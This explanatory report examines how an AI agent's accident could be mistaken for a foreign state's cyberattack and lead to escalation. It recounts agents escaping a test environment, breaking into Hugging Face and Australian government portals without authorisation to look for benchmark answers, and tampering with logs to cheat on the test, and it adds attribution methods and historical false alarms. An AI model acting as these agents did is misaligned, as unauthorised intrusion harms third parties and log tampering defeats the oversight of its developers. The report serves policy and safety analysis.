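# Escalation Risk from Mistaking an AI Accident for a Hostile State's Attack

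## Has an AI accident ever been mistaken for an attack?

An AI system that fails or acts outside its instructions can do damage that looks like the work of a foreign government. If the victim's government believes it is under attack, it may retaliate against a state that did nothing, and that state may hit back. The first real cases relevant to this risk occurred in the summer of 2026, when AI models belonging to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and got into Australian government websites without permission.

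No government blamed a foreign state in either case, but Hugging Face spent about a week treating the accident as a deliberate attack by unknown people.

An *AI agent* is an AI model that takes actions with software tools over many steps, without a person approving each one. Given a research question, an agent may run searches, write and execute code, and try a second website when the first one blocks it. An *AI accident* is harm that an AI system causes without any person or government intending it. If an agent steals passwords and copies private files, that is still an accident if nobody wanted it to happen. A company that runs a dangerous test behind weak barriers may be negligent, and a court may hold it liable, but the resulting harm is still an accident because the company did not mean to attack anyone.

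*Attribution* is a judgement, made with a stated degree of confidence, about who carried out an act and who is responsible for it. *Misattribution* is blaming a party that neither carried out nor ordered the act. *Escalation* is an increase in the severity or scope of a conflict, as when a country moves from diplomatic protest to sanctions, or when allies join a dispute between two countries.

To mistake an accident for a state's attack, a victim has to make two errors. It has to believe that someone intended the harm, and then blame the wrong party. Hugging Face made the first error but not the second.

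### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a public repository where developers share AI models and datasets. In early July OpenAI was testing some of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI (2026) later explained that the models found and used previously unknown software flaws to get from a closed test environment onto the open internet. Without instructions from any person, they then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

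*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI missed several signs, weeks ahead, that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Outside researchers later found that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as May, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (CNA, 2026), a Reuters story. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) is a software developer's chronology based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. It records that on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services and caused an outage. OpenAI cancelled the stolen credentials, repaired the flaw and carried on, and the main intrusion began five days later.

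The intrusion ran from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it, shut it down, and told the public on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) records what a competent victim could and could not work out from its own evidence. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and used its own AI tools to reconstruct the sequence in hours, work that would usually take days. It had first tried commercial American models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data, so it switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It also correctly recognised that the intrusion was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system".

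Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. It wrote that the model behind them might be a commercial one that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safety limits, or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. In both cases, the company assumed that an attacker was using the model. Its post does not mention the possibility that a developer's own test had escaped, although the software around the agents looked to Hugging Face like a kit for security research, which was a clue pointing that way. The company reported the matter to law enforcement but did not name a suspect or a state.

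OpenAI did not know the source of the breach either. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company read about the breach and wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. (Willison dates this first contact to 16 July.) On 19 July an internal alarm flagged strange activity connected with the ExploitGym test, but OpenAI's staff still saw no link to the Hugging Face breach. They found the link on 20 July, more or less by chance. While going through files that the agents had left in an outside account, they came across Hugging Face credentials and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had taken them. In its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

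The next day, 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

Twelve days had passed since the intrusion began, and for the first eleven OpenAI had not known that its own models were behind it. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the gap at roughly a week, but it was written before OpenAI published its own dates. The exact figure matters less than how the uncertainty ended. Each company held half of the evidence, and they put the halves together because OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about something else. The server name in Hugging Face's files was a strong hint, but it would also have fitted an intruder who had passed through OpenAI on the way. A victim who suspected a foreign intelligence service could reasonably have read it that way.

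The public does not know what the American government believed during those days. The FBI declined to comment when Forlini asked about the case for *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the same incident. According to Forlini, Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical post-mortem, pointed out that the agent ran destructive commands to Hugging Face's cloud systems only as simulations. That looks like good evidence that nobody was trying to do damage, but such evidence turns up in a post-mortem two weeks later, and a patient spy might leave the same trace. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that even OpenAI, with all of its own records, first understood the case mainly as a security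 problem and only later as misalignment, which means a model pursuing its task in ways that its developer never intended.

### Australia, June to October 2026

In Australia, the party at fault discovered the incident before the affected government did. The fullest chronology is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The times below are Australian.

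- **19 June, around 4 to 5am** (18 June in the United States). An internal OpenAI agent, without the safeguards of the public models, is researching medical spending. It tries and fails to get non-public data from one health agency. It then turns to a statistics portal that Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieves both public and non-public data. Nobody in the Australian government notices.
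- **By 12 August.** OpenAI's security team has logged the incident, after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs.
- **10 September, 2.42am.** OpenAI sends an email about it to an address where Services Australia collects security tips from the public.
- **11 September, 2.12pm.** Services Australia's security staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September.** They confirm that the weakness described in the email is real.
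- **About 19 September.** The prime minister's office hears of the incident, nine days after the email. So do the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
- **22 September.** OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing.
- **24 September** (23 September in New York). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, speaks to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then makes the breach public.

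From the intrusion to the email took 83 days. OpenAI knew for at least the last 29 of them.

Uncertainty remained in the twelve days after the email, even though OpenAI had told the government who was responsible, described the weakness and offered supporting evidence. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said that before the briefing on 22 September officials were still unsure what the agent had done (AP, 2026). Albanese announced an inquiry that would examine, among other things, how the security agencies had missed the intrusion. He also told reporters that he assumed there were commercial reasons for the agent's interest in how much Australia spends on particular medicines. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reports the company's statement that its models had been looking up answers to questions about Australia for an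 internal evaluation. Albanese inferred a motive even though he knew who was responsible and had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive. The inference was natural, because a search for drug spending figures suggests that someone wanted the information.

People have since disputed whether the agent hacked anything. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported on 25 September that archived copies of the portal's code sent visitors to an entry point that required no login, so the agent may simply have gone where the site directed it. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in the same article that it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. The documents from November count against the explanation that the agent only followed the site's directions. OpenAI's email had described a weakness through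 which the model read parts of internal program files and left a small test file on the server, and Services Australia's staff had confirmed a weakness. By then OpenAI had also conceded, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that its models accessed government websites in ways they "were not authorised to". The portal could have had both an open entry point and a real flaw. When the dispute began, three months after the intrusion, OpenAI had already admitted responsibility, but neither side had released the agent's activity logs, and outsiders were still arguing about what kind of intrusion it was.

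More cases emerged. On 25 September, according to Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, OpenAI said that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several American government websites, including that of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. OpenAI found no sign of a compromise there. The same day Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. On 2 October OpenAI named a second Australian agency, the New South Wales parks service, from which a model had collected unpublished fire statistics. The state government believes this happened in June. ABC News reported that OpenAI had informed state officials only on 1 October. The company expected its wider review to take months, so further cases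 would not be surprising.

### No government has blamed a state, so far

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have publicly and formally blamed a foreign state for what turned out to be an AI accident, either in the two cases above or in any other.

These cases are only mildly reassuring, because neither tested how a government would react to an intrusion by an unknown culprit. Hugging Face saw the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, which is when people start to suspect foreign powers. But the victim was a private company, the damage was limited, and OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure. In Australia the victim was a government, but it learned of the intrusion and the culprit at the same time, so officials never had to guess.

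The danger arises when a government detects an intruder in its own systems while the AI's developer is still unaware of the incident. If someone at Services Australia had spotted the agent on 19 June, and OpenAI's review had run on the same schedule, OpenAI would have had no record of the incident to give Australian officials for almost eight weeks. Officials might well have concluded that it was petty crime or nothing much, since the data were, in the words of the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, "not particularly sensitive". If the agent had entered a hospital network or a power grid instead of a statistics portal, they would have been under far more pressure to name someone.

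Good relations between the countries also helped. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Hall in *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that Australia wants OpenAI there, so the two "should be able to figure it out". Hall called it a small relief that this had happened to a close American ally. Two incidents with a cooperative developer and a friendly victim are weak evidence of what would happen if an American agent got into a Chinese ministry's systems, or a Chinese agent into the Pentagon's.

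The record may also miss some mistakes. A wrong accusation can be recognised as wrong only once somebody has found the real cause. If the developer never looks, or looks and keeps quiet, the accusation will be recorded as correct. Officials may also have suspected a state in private and dropped the idea without telling anyone. The CNAS analysts quote Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who says that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that hurt outsiders, while those that stay inside a company's own systems can remain hidden. The absence of known cases therefore probably means that no spectacular mistake has happened, but it cannot rule out small ones.

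A spectacular mistake would need a chain of events, and each link depends on the one before.

1. **Failure.** An AI agent does harm that nobody intended, in a system that belongs to someone else. The Australian case stopped here, since the government noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to it.
2. **Suspicion.** The victim notices, takes the harm for a deliberate act and begins to ask who would want to do this. Hugging Face was at this point until 20 July. Contact with the real source can end the matter quietly, and between rival governments a channel such as the one for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 might serve the same purpose.
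3. **Public blame.** A government names a foreign state. From now on a correction costs it something, because it has to admit the error in front of its own voters and its allies.
4. **Response.** The government acts on the accusation. It may expel diplomats or impose sanctions, it may break into the other side's networks, and in the worst case it may use force.
5. **Counter-response.** The accused state knows that it did nothing. What it sees is an unprovoked hostile act, perhaps with a false accusation as the pretext, and it answers in kind. Its reasoning may be perfectly sound, and so may that of the first government, given what each of them believes about the original failure.

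## Why might an AI accident look like a state's work?

Government investigators developed their methods for working out who is behind an intrusion over years of tracking human spies and criminals. Several of the clues they rely on can mislead them when the intruder is an AI agent that nobody sent.

### How investigators get from computer records to a name

Attributing an intrusion can mean tracing it to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, or to the party ultimately responsible, as *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) distinguishes. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly separates whose autonomous system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. A finding on one of these does not settle the others. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had deployed its own system, but no one at OpenAI or elsewhere had ordered an intrusion.

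The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a report for the US Congress, says American investigators start with technical traces: the intruder's techniques, any malicious software left behind, and the servers that sent it commands. A server's location proves little by itself. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, warns that an operation's origin in a state's government infrastructure is "usually insufficient evidence" for attributing the operation to that state.

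Analysts then compare the traces with the habits of groups they already follow. ORF America (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that defenders rarely catch an intruder in the act, so much depends on this matching. Security firms call the most capable groups *advanced persistent threats* and give them numbers or code names. Under TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework*, the firm's analysts give a new cluster of activity a temporary name and score the evidence before treating the cluster as an established group, because intruders share infrastructure and sometimes imitate each other on purpose. Private firms usually identify only the group and leave it to governments to name the state behind it.

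Governments can also use secret intelligence, such as intercepted messages and human sources. It is often the strongest evidence, but outsiders cannot check it. After the United States accused Russia of hacking the Democratic National Committee in 2016, US agencies published a technical report that contained little forensic evidence for the accusation, according to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*. In January 2017 the intelligence agencies gave the president and members of Congress a classified briefing and released an unclassified version of their assessment.

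Investigators also ask why anyone would choose this victim or want these files. In an accident, nobody chose the victim or wanted the files, but asking about motive encourages investigators to come up with a culprit.

Finally, officials make a political choice about whether to blame someone publicly, and their statements leave out much of the analysts' doubt. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some of these statements mentioned evidence and only a few gave a level of confidence.

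American agencies have standard terms for that confidence. The Congressional Research Service takes its definitions from a 2018 guide by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies:

- **High confidence:** investigators believe beyond a reasonable doubt, and without a viable alternative, that the named party is responsible.
- **Moderate confidence:** they find the evidence clear and convincing, but alternatives are possible.
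- **Low confidence:** the evidence points to a particular actor, but there are significant gaps in the information.

None of these confidence levels comes with a percentage. High confidence also depends on which alternatives investigators considered. If they considered only states and criminals, and then ruled out criminals, no viable alternative to a state remains, and they can sincerely report high confidence in a wrong answer. The Congressional Research Service sorts its selected cyberattacks from 2012 to 2024 into 44 campaigns by states and 33 by criminals. Those categories were sensible for that period, but they don't include accidents.

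### What an agent does to the clues

A skilled cyberattack used to be a fairly good sign that a state was behind it. Criminals have fewer resources than states, and the Congressional Research Service describes them as less likely to use novel techniques. OpenAI reports that its agents exploited unknown software flaws and, in under 13 hours, went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control across several clusters of machines. A few years ago, an analyst who saw this would have suspected a well-funded team working in shifts.

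Other AI systems have shown hacking skills like those of the Hugging Face agents, and individuals can use them too. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a British government test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, although it struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites a lone operator who used two commercial AI products to break into several Mexican government bodies.

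Some security researchers were less impressed by the Hugging Face intrusion, finding it noisy and its techniques old, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. Forlini noted that most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed. An analyst could take the noise as a sign that no first-rate spy agency was involved. But it would not rule out every state, because some state groups work fast and aggressively and don't much mind being detected.

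Infrastructure was an even worse guide to who was responsible, because tracing it would have led investigators to a series of bystanders. Human intruders often rent servers or register web addresses, and if they reuse them, investigators can connect one operation with another. OpenAI's agents had no servers or web addresses of their own. They picked up passwords and access keys that other people had accidentally left on the public internet. They passed commands and stolen data through public websites and a stranger's storage account, and launched the main intrusion from a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

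The agents took indirect routes out of their test environment because OpenAI had blocked the direct ones and these happened to work. A careful spy would do much the same to avoid discovery. One agent encrypted a stolen archive and split it into five pieces before moving it, and Hugging Face wrote of having to separate real damage from "decoy activity". Investigators naturally see concealment as evidence of intent, but here they would have been wrong, at least about human intent.

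In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI attackers show the habits by which analysts recognise known hacking groups. They gave a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, written profiles of five state-linked groups: three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean. Agents with these profiles attacked two simulated networks in 20 runs, each time against an AI defender with a 30-minute head start. Whatever the profile, the agents began by scanning the network and guessing passwords.

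On the simulated military network, internal barriers stopped almost all the agents early, so they left few traces that an analyst could have connected with a particular group. On the simulated office network, the agents got further in all ten runs and began to behave more like the groups they were imitating. Between 55% and 80% of the techniques they used appeared in the public profile of the real group. In eight of these runs, the agents also took over the defender's monitoring software and used it to send commands, which none of the profiles had suggested.

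The result is suggestive but applies only imperfectly to accidents, because Balassone and colleagues told their agents to imitate someone. None of the 20 runs used an agent without a profile, so some of the match may come from techniques that any competent intruder uses deep inside a network. If so, a competent agent might resemble a state group even without imitating anyone. An alert analyst could also catch some differences, since the agents used no custom malware and did not break in through targeted phishing emails, as the real groups often do.

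Most criminals want money, so when an intruder takes data and demands no ransom, espionage seems the obvious explanation. Canfil (2016) warned in *Honing Cyber Attribution* that the standard technical methods produce false positives, and that states probably back attacks under narrower conditions than people commonly assume. AI accidents add another possible source of misattribution, because an agent may seek something that is worthless to a thief.

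The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face was looking for test answers. According to the company's technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) reproduces at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the intruder accessed the contents of only five customer datasets. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym. In hindsight, this was probably Hugging Face's best clue to the intruder's motive. But an investigator who didn't know about the escaped test could still have suspected a state, since a foreign cyber unit might well want a collection of worked hacking problems.

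Investigators have caught many hackers through human habits and mistakes, such as keeping office hours, misspelling words in their own language or logging in to the wrong account. An AI agent, which can work through a weekend, leaves much less of this evidence. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that defenders built their security frameworks around identifiable human operators. They describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where about 17,000 people were behind more than 1.5 million agent accounts. Even when somebody is responsible for an agent, that person may be hard to find.

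Recognising that the intruder is an AI agent does not help much in telling an accident from a state's attack. Hugging Face had recognised this by 16 July, but Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published the day before OpenAI came forward, still presented the case as one of the first cyberattacks driven by an AI agent. States use agents too. Chocron and colleagues mention a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming agent, against roughly thirty targets. The same product might therefore be involved in both an espionage campaign and an accident.

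### Why the developer's logs matter so much

Chocron and colleagues describe the evidence as divided between the victim and the company that hosts the model. The victim can see what the agent did to its systems, but not which account was running the model. The company has records of the account and of all the model's inputs and outputs, but it can't see the damage, so it has no particular reason to examine that session among a great many others.

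Hugging Face had more evidence than most victims would. While fighting off the intrusion, it recovered some of the agent's own logs from the program on Modal's platform from which the agent had launched the intrusion, and used them to reconstruct the agent's actions in detail. But even a complete list of actions can't show whether a person asked for them.

The developer's records can show whether anyone ordered an AI agent's intrusion. They contain the task the agent received and often the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. If Hugging Face had traced the intrusion to OpenAI's network without help, it still would not have known whether an employee had ordered the break-in, an outsider had taken over the test, or the agents had acted without orders. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary for security professionals, could state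 that there was no external adversary only because OpenAI had supplied the missing information.

Chocron and colleagues propose a faster way to link an agent to an AI company's logs. An authority, such as a police force, would place a distinctive phrase in material the agent was about to read, then ask AI companies to search their logs for that phrase within a narrow period. The search could be fairly quick and avoid weeks of uncertainty, as long as the agent is still active and the authority can get it to read the phrase.

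The method does not cover models that operators run entirely on their own machines. It also depends on the AI company answering honestly. In an accident like the one at Hugging Face, the company that holds the logs also caused the damage, so it has an interest in what the search finds. A foreign government may not believe a log showing that no one intended harm, even if the log is genuine.

Investigators also cannot assume that the logs are intact. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs as part of trying to cheat on the test. Somebody therefore has to compare the developer's records with the victim's, as the two companies did in July.

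### An invented example

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether analysts consider an accident at all. All the numbers are invented.

A government finds a skilled intruder in one of its networks. The intruder tries thousands of things that fail, hides behind other people's accounts, copies some odd files and never asks for money. Going by past cases, analysts start with probabilities, called *priors*, of 0.60 that a state is responsible, 0.30 for criminals and 0.10 for an AI accident. They then estimate how likely this behaviour would be under each explanation: 0.20 for a state, whose spies would normally be quieter and choose better files; 0.05 for criminals, who would normally want money; and 0.80 for an accident.

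Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and divides the result by the sum of all these products.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of this behaviour | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.120 | 56% |
| Criminals | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 7% |
| AI accident | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 37% |
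| Total | 1.00 | | 0.215 | 100% |

A state is still the most likely explanation, at about 56%, but there is more than a one-in-three chance that nobody meant any harm. If the analysts never list "accident" as a possibility, only the first two products remain, and the probability that a state was responsible rises to 0.120 ÷ (0.120 + 0.015), or about 89%.

The analysts have the same evidence in both versions, and in each they judge a state eight times as likely as criminals. A probability of 89% with only one weak alternative could be described as moderate confidence, and some officials would be tempted to call it high. At 56%, with a strong alternative, anything above low confidence would be hard to defend.

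The result is sensitive to the prior for an accident. If that prior were 0.01 instead of 0.10, with 0.66 for a state and 0.33 for criminals, the probability of a state would be about 84%, close to the 89% that analysts get by ignoring accidents. Ignoring accidents did little harm while they were that rare, but nobody knows the right prior now. The prior for a state is hardly more certain. States were responsible for 44 of the 77 cases (57%) on the Congressional Research Service's list, but the list includes only incidents that the American government had publicly attributed, and those may not be typical.

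The same arithmetic applies to a search of the developers' logs. Suppose the government asks all the large AI companies to search their records, and they find nothing. If such a search would miss a real accident half the time, the product for an accident falls from 0.080 to 0.040. The probability of a state rises to about 69%, and an accident still has a 23% chance. A miss rate of one half is plausible. When OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face about the breach on 17 July, it did not yet know that its own agents were behind it. If a company instead found the stolen credentials in its own test records, an accident would become close to certain.

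### Is attribution getting better anyway?

Investigators could plausibly tell an AI accident from a state's attack, because governments have become better at attribution over the past decade and more open about it. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung found that public accusations had become more specific and that states increasingly coordinated them. Coordination helps much less when allies all rely on one country's intelligence than when they check the evidence separately, because they will repeat any mistake that country makes.

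Lin says that attribution always involves some uncertainty, but that attackers can never be sure of staying hidden either. An accident ought to be easier to trace than a good spy operation, because nobody is trying to hide its source. OpenAI's agents left the name of an OpenAI server in Hugging Face's records, which a competent spy would have tried hard to avoid. Chocron and colleagues want to replace the existing methods, but accept that ordinary investigation is sufficient for individual incidents. They object that each case needs a slow inquiry across several organisations, and that agents could produce cases faster than investigators can work through them. For a single serious incident between two governments, the delay is probably the bigger worry.

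AI also speeds up defenders' work. Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion because a language model was sorting its security alerts, and the company used AI again to reconstruct what had happened. *AURA* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that gather reports on an incident, retrieve background knowledge, propose a culprit and explain the choice in plain language. It reports that this significantly improved the quality of both the attribution and the explanations.

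Fast automated attributions can be wrong. Balassone and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models made inconsistent and overconfident attributions, particularly when they had few labelled examples. Models can learn from many documented state operations but only a handful of documented AI accidents. An automated system that can choose only among known groups will pick one of them, possibly within hours, long before the developer has searched its logs.

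## How did past false alarms and wrong accusations end?

Long before AI agents existed, governments mistook other things for attacks, including sunlight on clouds and a contractor logging in while on holiday. One of the eight cases below ended in war. Most of the others ended within minutes or days, for reasons that only partly apply to an AI accident.

### Four accusations

The American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour on the evening of 15 February 1898, killing more than 260 of its crew. Cuba was then a Spanish colony in revolt, and many Americans already wanted their government to side with the rebels. The ship's captain, Charles Sigsbee, telegraphed that night to ask the public to withhold judgment until a further report, but several newspapers blamed Spain within days.

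The US Navy convened a court of inquiry, which questioned survivors and sent divers to the wreck. After four weeks it concluded that a mine under the hull had set off ammunition in the ship's forward magazines. Its main evidence was that the keel and bottom plates had bent upwards, as if pushed from below. The court said it could not establish who was responsible. Spain's own inquiry blamed an explosion inside the ship, partly because witnesses had seen neither a column of water nor dead fish. The Americans had turned down a Spanish offer to investigate jointly. Philip Alger, the navy's explosives specialist, had suggested in the first week that a coal fire was the cause, but the court never called him.

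President William McKinley sent the findings to Congress on 28 March. By 25 April, ten weeks after the explosion, the two countries were at war. Spain lost Cuba, Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines.

Engineers exposed the wreck in 1911, and a second naval board again blamed a mine, though a smaller one in a different place. In 1976 Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, and two engineers published a study that pointed to an explosion inside the ship, most likely after a coal bunker fire heated the adjacent magazine. Computer modelling for *National Geographic* in 1998 found that either a fire or a mine could have done the damage, and specialists still disagree.

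The accusation is unproven and may stay that way. Even a mine would not have implicated the Spanish government, since Cuban rebels or Spanish officers acting on their own could have laid it. Historians also differ over how much the explosion mattered, because the two countries were already quarrelling over Cuba. The case does show that time alone is not much of a safeguard, since the Americans had ten weeks and spent four of them gathering evidence without Spain.

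A century later, in February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified computer systems of the US Defense Department. American investigators, who named the case Solar Sunrise, traced part of the intruders' route to an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq, according to the National Security Archive (2023), a research group that publishes declassified documents. The United States was then sending about 2,000 marines to the Persian Gulf because Iraq had barred weapons inspectors from certain sites. Some of the computers handled troop logistics. The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security* reported that John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told President Clinton the intrusions might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps by Iraq.

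Hamre's own account, quoted in Kozaryn (1998), *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, is calmer. He said that after about a week officials were convinced it was probably hackers, but could not be sure because of the overseas link. The Pentagon set up a crisis team and worked in 24-hour shifts. After three weeks investigators found two 16-year-olds in California and an older Israeli teenager who had been guiding them. The United States is not known to have taken any action against Iraq over the intrusions. Officials were careful, but the timing also helped. On 23 February the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, reached a deal with Iraq on inspections, which removed the immediate reason for air strikes. If bombing had started in the second week of the intrusions, officials would have found it much harder to treat them as a prank.

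On 10 November 2011, an Illinois state intelligence centre wrongly reported that someone using a Russian internet address had broken into a rural water district's control system and burned out a pump by switching it on and off. There had been no intruder, but the memo leaked. *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report* (Zetter, 2011) describes dozens of sensational stories about what was supposedly the first known destruction of American infrastructure by a hacker.

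The Russian address came from Jim Mimlitz, an American contractor who had logged in while on holiday in Russia, five months before the pump failed. Investigators assumed that somebody had stolen his password, and nobody phoned him to check. He told the Associated Press (2011) that he could have cleared the matter up quickly.

ICS-CERT, the federal team responsible for the security of industrial control systems, heard about the report on 16 November and sent people to the site. In its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), published on 23 November, the team said that it and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion. A senior official told the Christian Science Monitor for *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs?* that this utility had kept good enough logs to rule out an intrusion, and that many utilities do not. Correcting the mistake had taken 13 days. Meanwhile, an intelligence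 office in the Department of Homeland Security had passed the false story on to Congress and the intelligence agencies, according to a Senate inquiry described in Reason's *DHS Spread False Report of Hacking of Water Pump*. The department later defended its report as a success because it had generated interest, according to the ACLU's *DHS Issued False ‘Water Pump Hack’ Report; Called It a ‘Success’*.

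The most dangerous of the recent cases was also one of the quickest to clear up. On 15 November 2022, while Russia was firing missiles at targets across Ukraine, an explosion killed two people at a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Poland is a member of NATO. Photographs of the debris soon suggested an S-300, a Soviet-designed air-defence missile that Ukraine uses, according to a chronology by the online magazine Responsible Statecraft (2022). But shortly before 2pm in Washington, the Associated Press reported in a one-sentence alert, based on one anonymous American intelligence official, that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Within minutes, well-known commentators were calling on NATO to act.

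After a missile hit Poland, the country raised its military readiness, and its leaders considered requesting formal talks under NATO's treaty, as any member can if it feels threatened. President Biden said the missile's trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day, Polish President Andrzej Duda said there was no evidence that Russia had fired it, as SBS's *Deadly missile that hit Poland likely came from Ukraine's air defences* reported. NATO secretary-general Jens Stoltenberg (2022) said a Ukrainian air-defence missile had probably gone astray, and that Russia bore ultimate responsibility because it had started the war. The Associated Press withdrew its story that a Russian missile had hit Poland and fired the reporter, according to the Daily News' *Associated Press fires reporter over fake news on Russian missile hitting Poland* (2022).

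The phrase "Russian-made missile" was accurate but misled people, because both armies had S-300s. Naming the country where an AI model was made could mislead people in the same way if anyone can download the model.

President Zelensky of Ukraine did not accept the correction. MIA's *Zelensky still believes Russia fired missile that struck Poland* reported that he asked for a joint inquiry and access to the data. Polish prosecutors concluded in September 2023 that the missile was Ukrainian, as The Kyiv Independent's *Polish government confirms Ukrainian air defense missile fell on Polish soil* (2023) reported. They later suspended their investigation because Ukraine would not cooperate, according to Amru's *The investigation into the fall of the rocket in Pshevodovo was suspended*. In 2025 Duda, by then out of office, claimed that Zelensky had pressed him to blame Russia, though this rests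 on his word.

### Four nuclear alarms

In the nuclear cases, officers had to decide whether there was an attack, but not who the attacker was. Forden estimates in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that each of the four alarms probably lasted less than ten minutes. The two American alarms came from NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missiles.

| Date | What the screens showed | Actual cause | Why people rejected it | What they did meanwhile |
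|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A massive Soviet attack | Data from a simulated attack in the live system | Satellites and radars saw nothing | Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off |
| 3 June 1980 | Two missiles, then none, then 200 | A faulty computer chip | Satellites and radars saw nothing, and the numbers made no sense | Bomber crews started their engines |
| 26 September 1983 | Several American missiles | Sunlight on high clouds | The duty officer thought a real attack would be bigger | He kept the alarm from his superiors |
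| 25 January 1995 | A possible American missile off Norway | A Norwegian research rocket | It flew away from Russia, and satellites probably showed no other launches | President Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase |

The 1979 alarm was the most convincing. The simulation was realistic, and according to a later posting by the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles on their way. The usual explanation is that a technician loaded the wrong training tape, but the Archive's earlier collection, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), attributes the alarm to test software that somehow got into the live display, a fault NORAD could never reproduce. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account for President Carter. Brown wrote that officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute and established in less than six minutes that the attack was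 not real.

The 1980 alarm came from a dummy message that NORAD kept sending to the other command posts to test its lines. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Two senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. At 2.26am the display at the bomber command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff there phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch.

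Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983, was in a worse position to judge an alarm than the Americans had been. The Soviet warning satellites had been operating for only about a year, and his superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive. He reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. Forden adds that the Soviet Union might have fired if the sunlight that caused the alarm had produced hundreds of false launches. Petrov's reasoning would therefore have failed in a false alarm like the American one of 1979.

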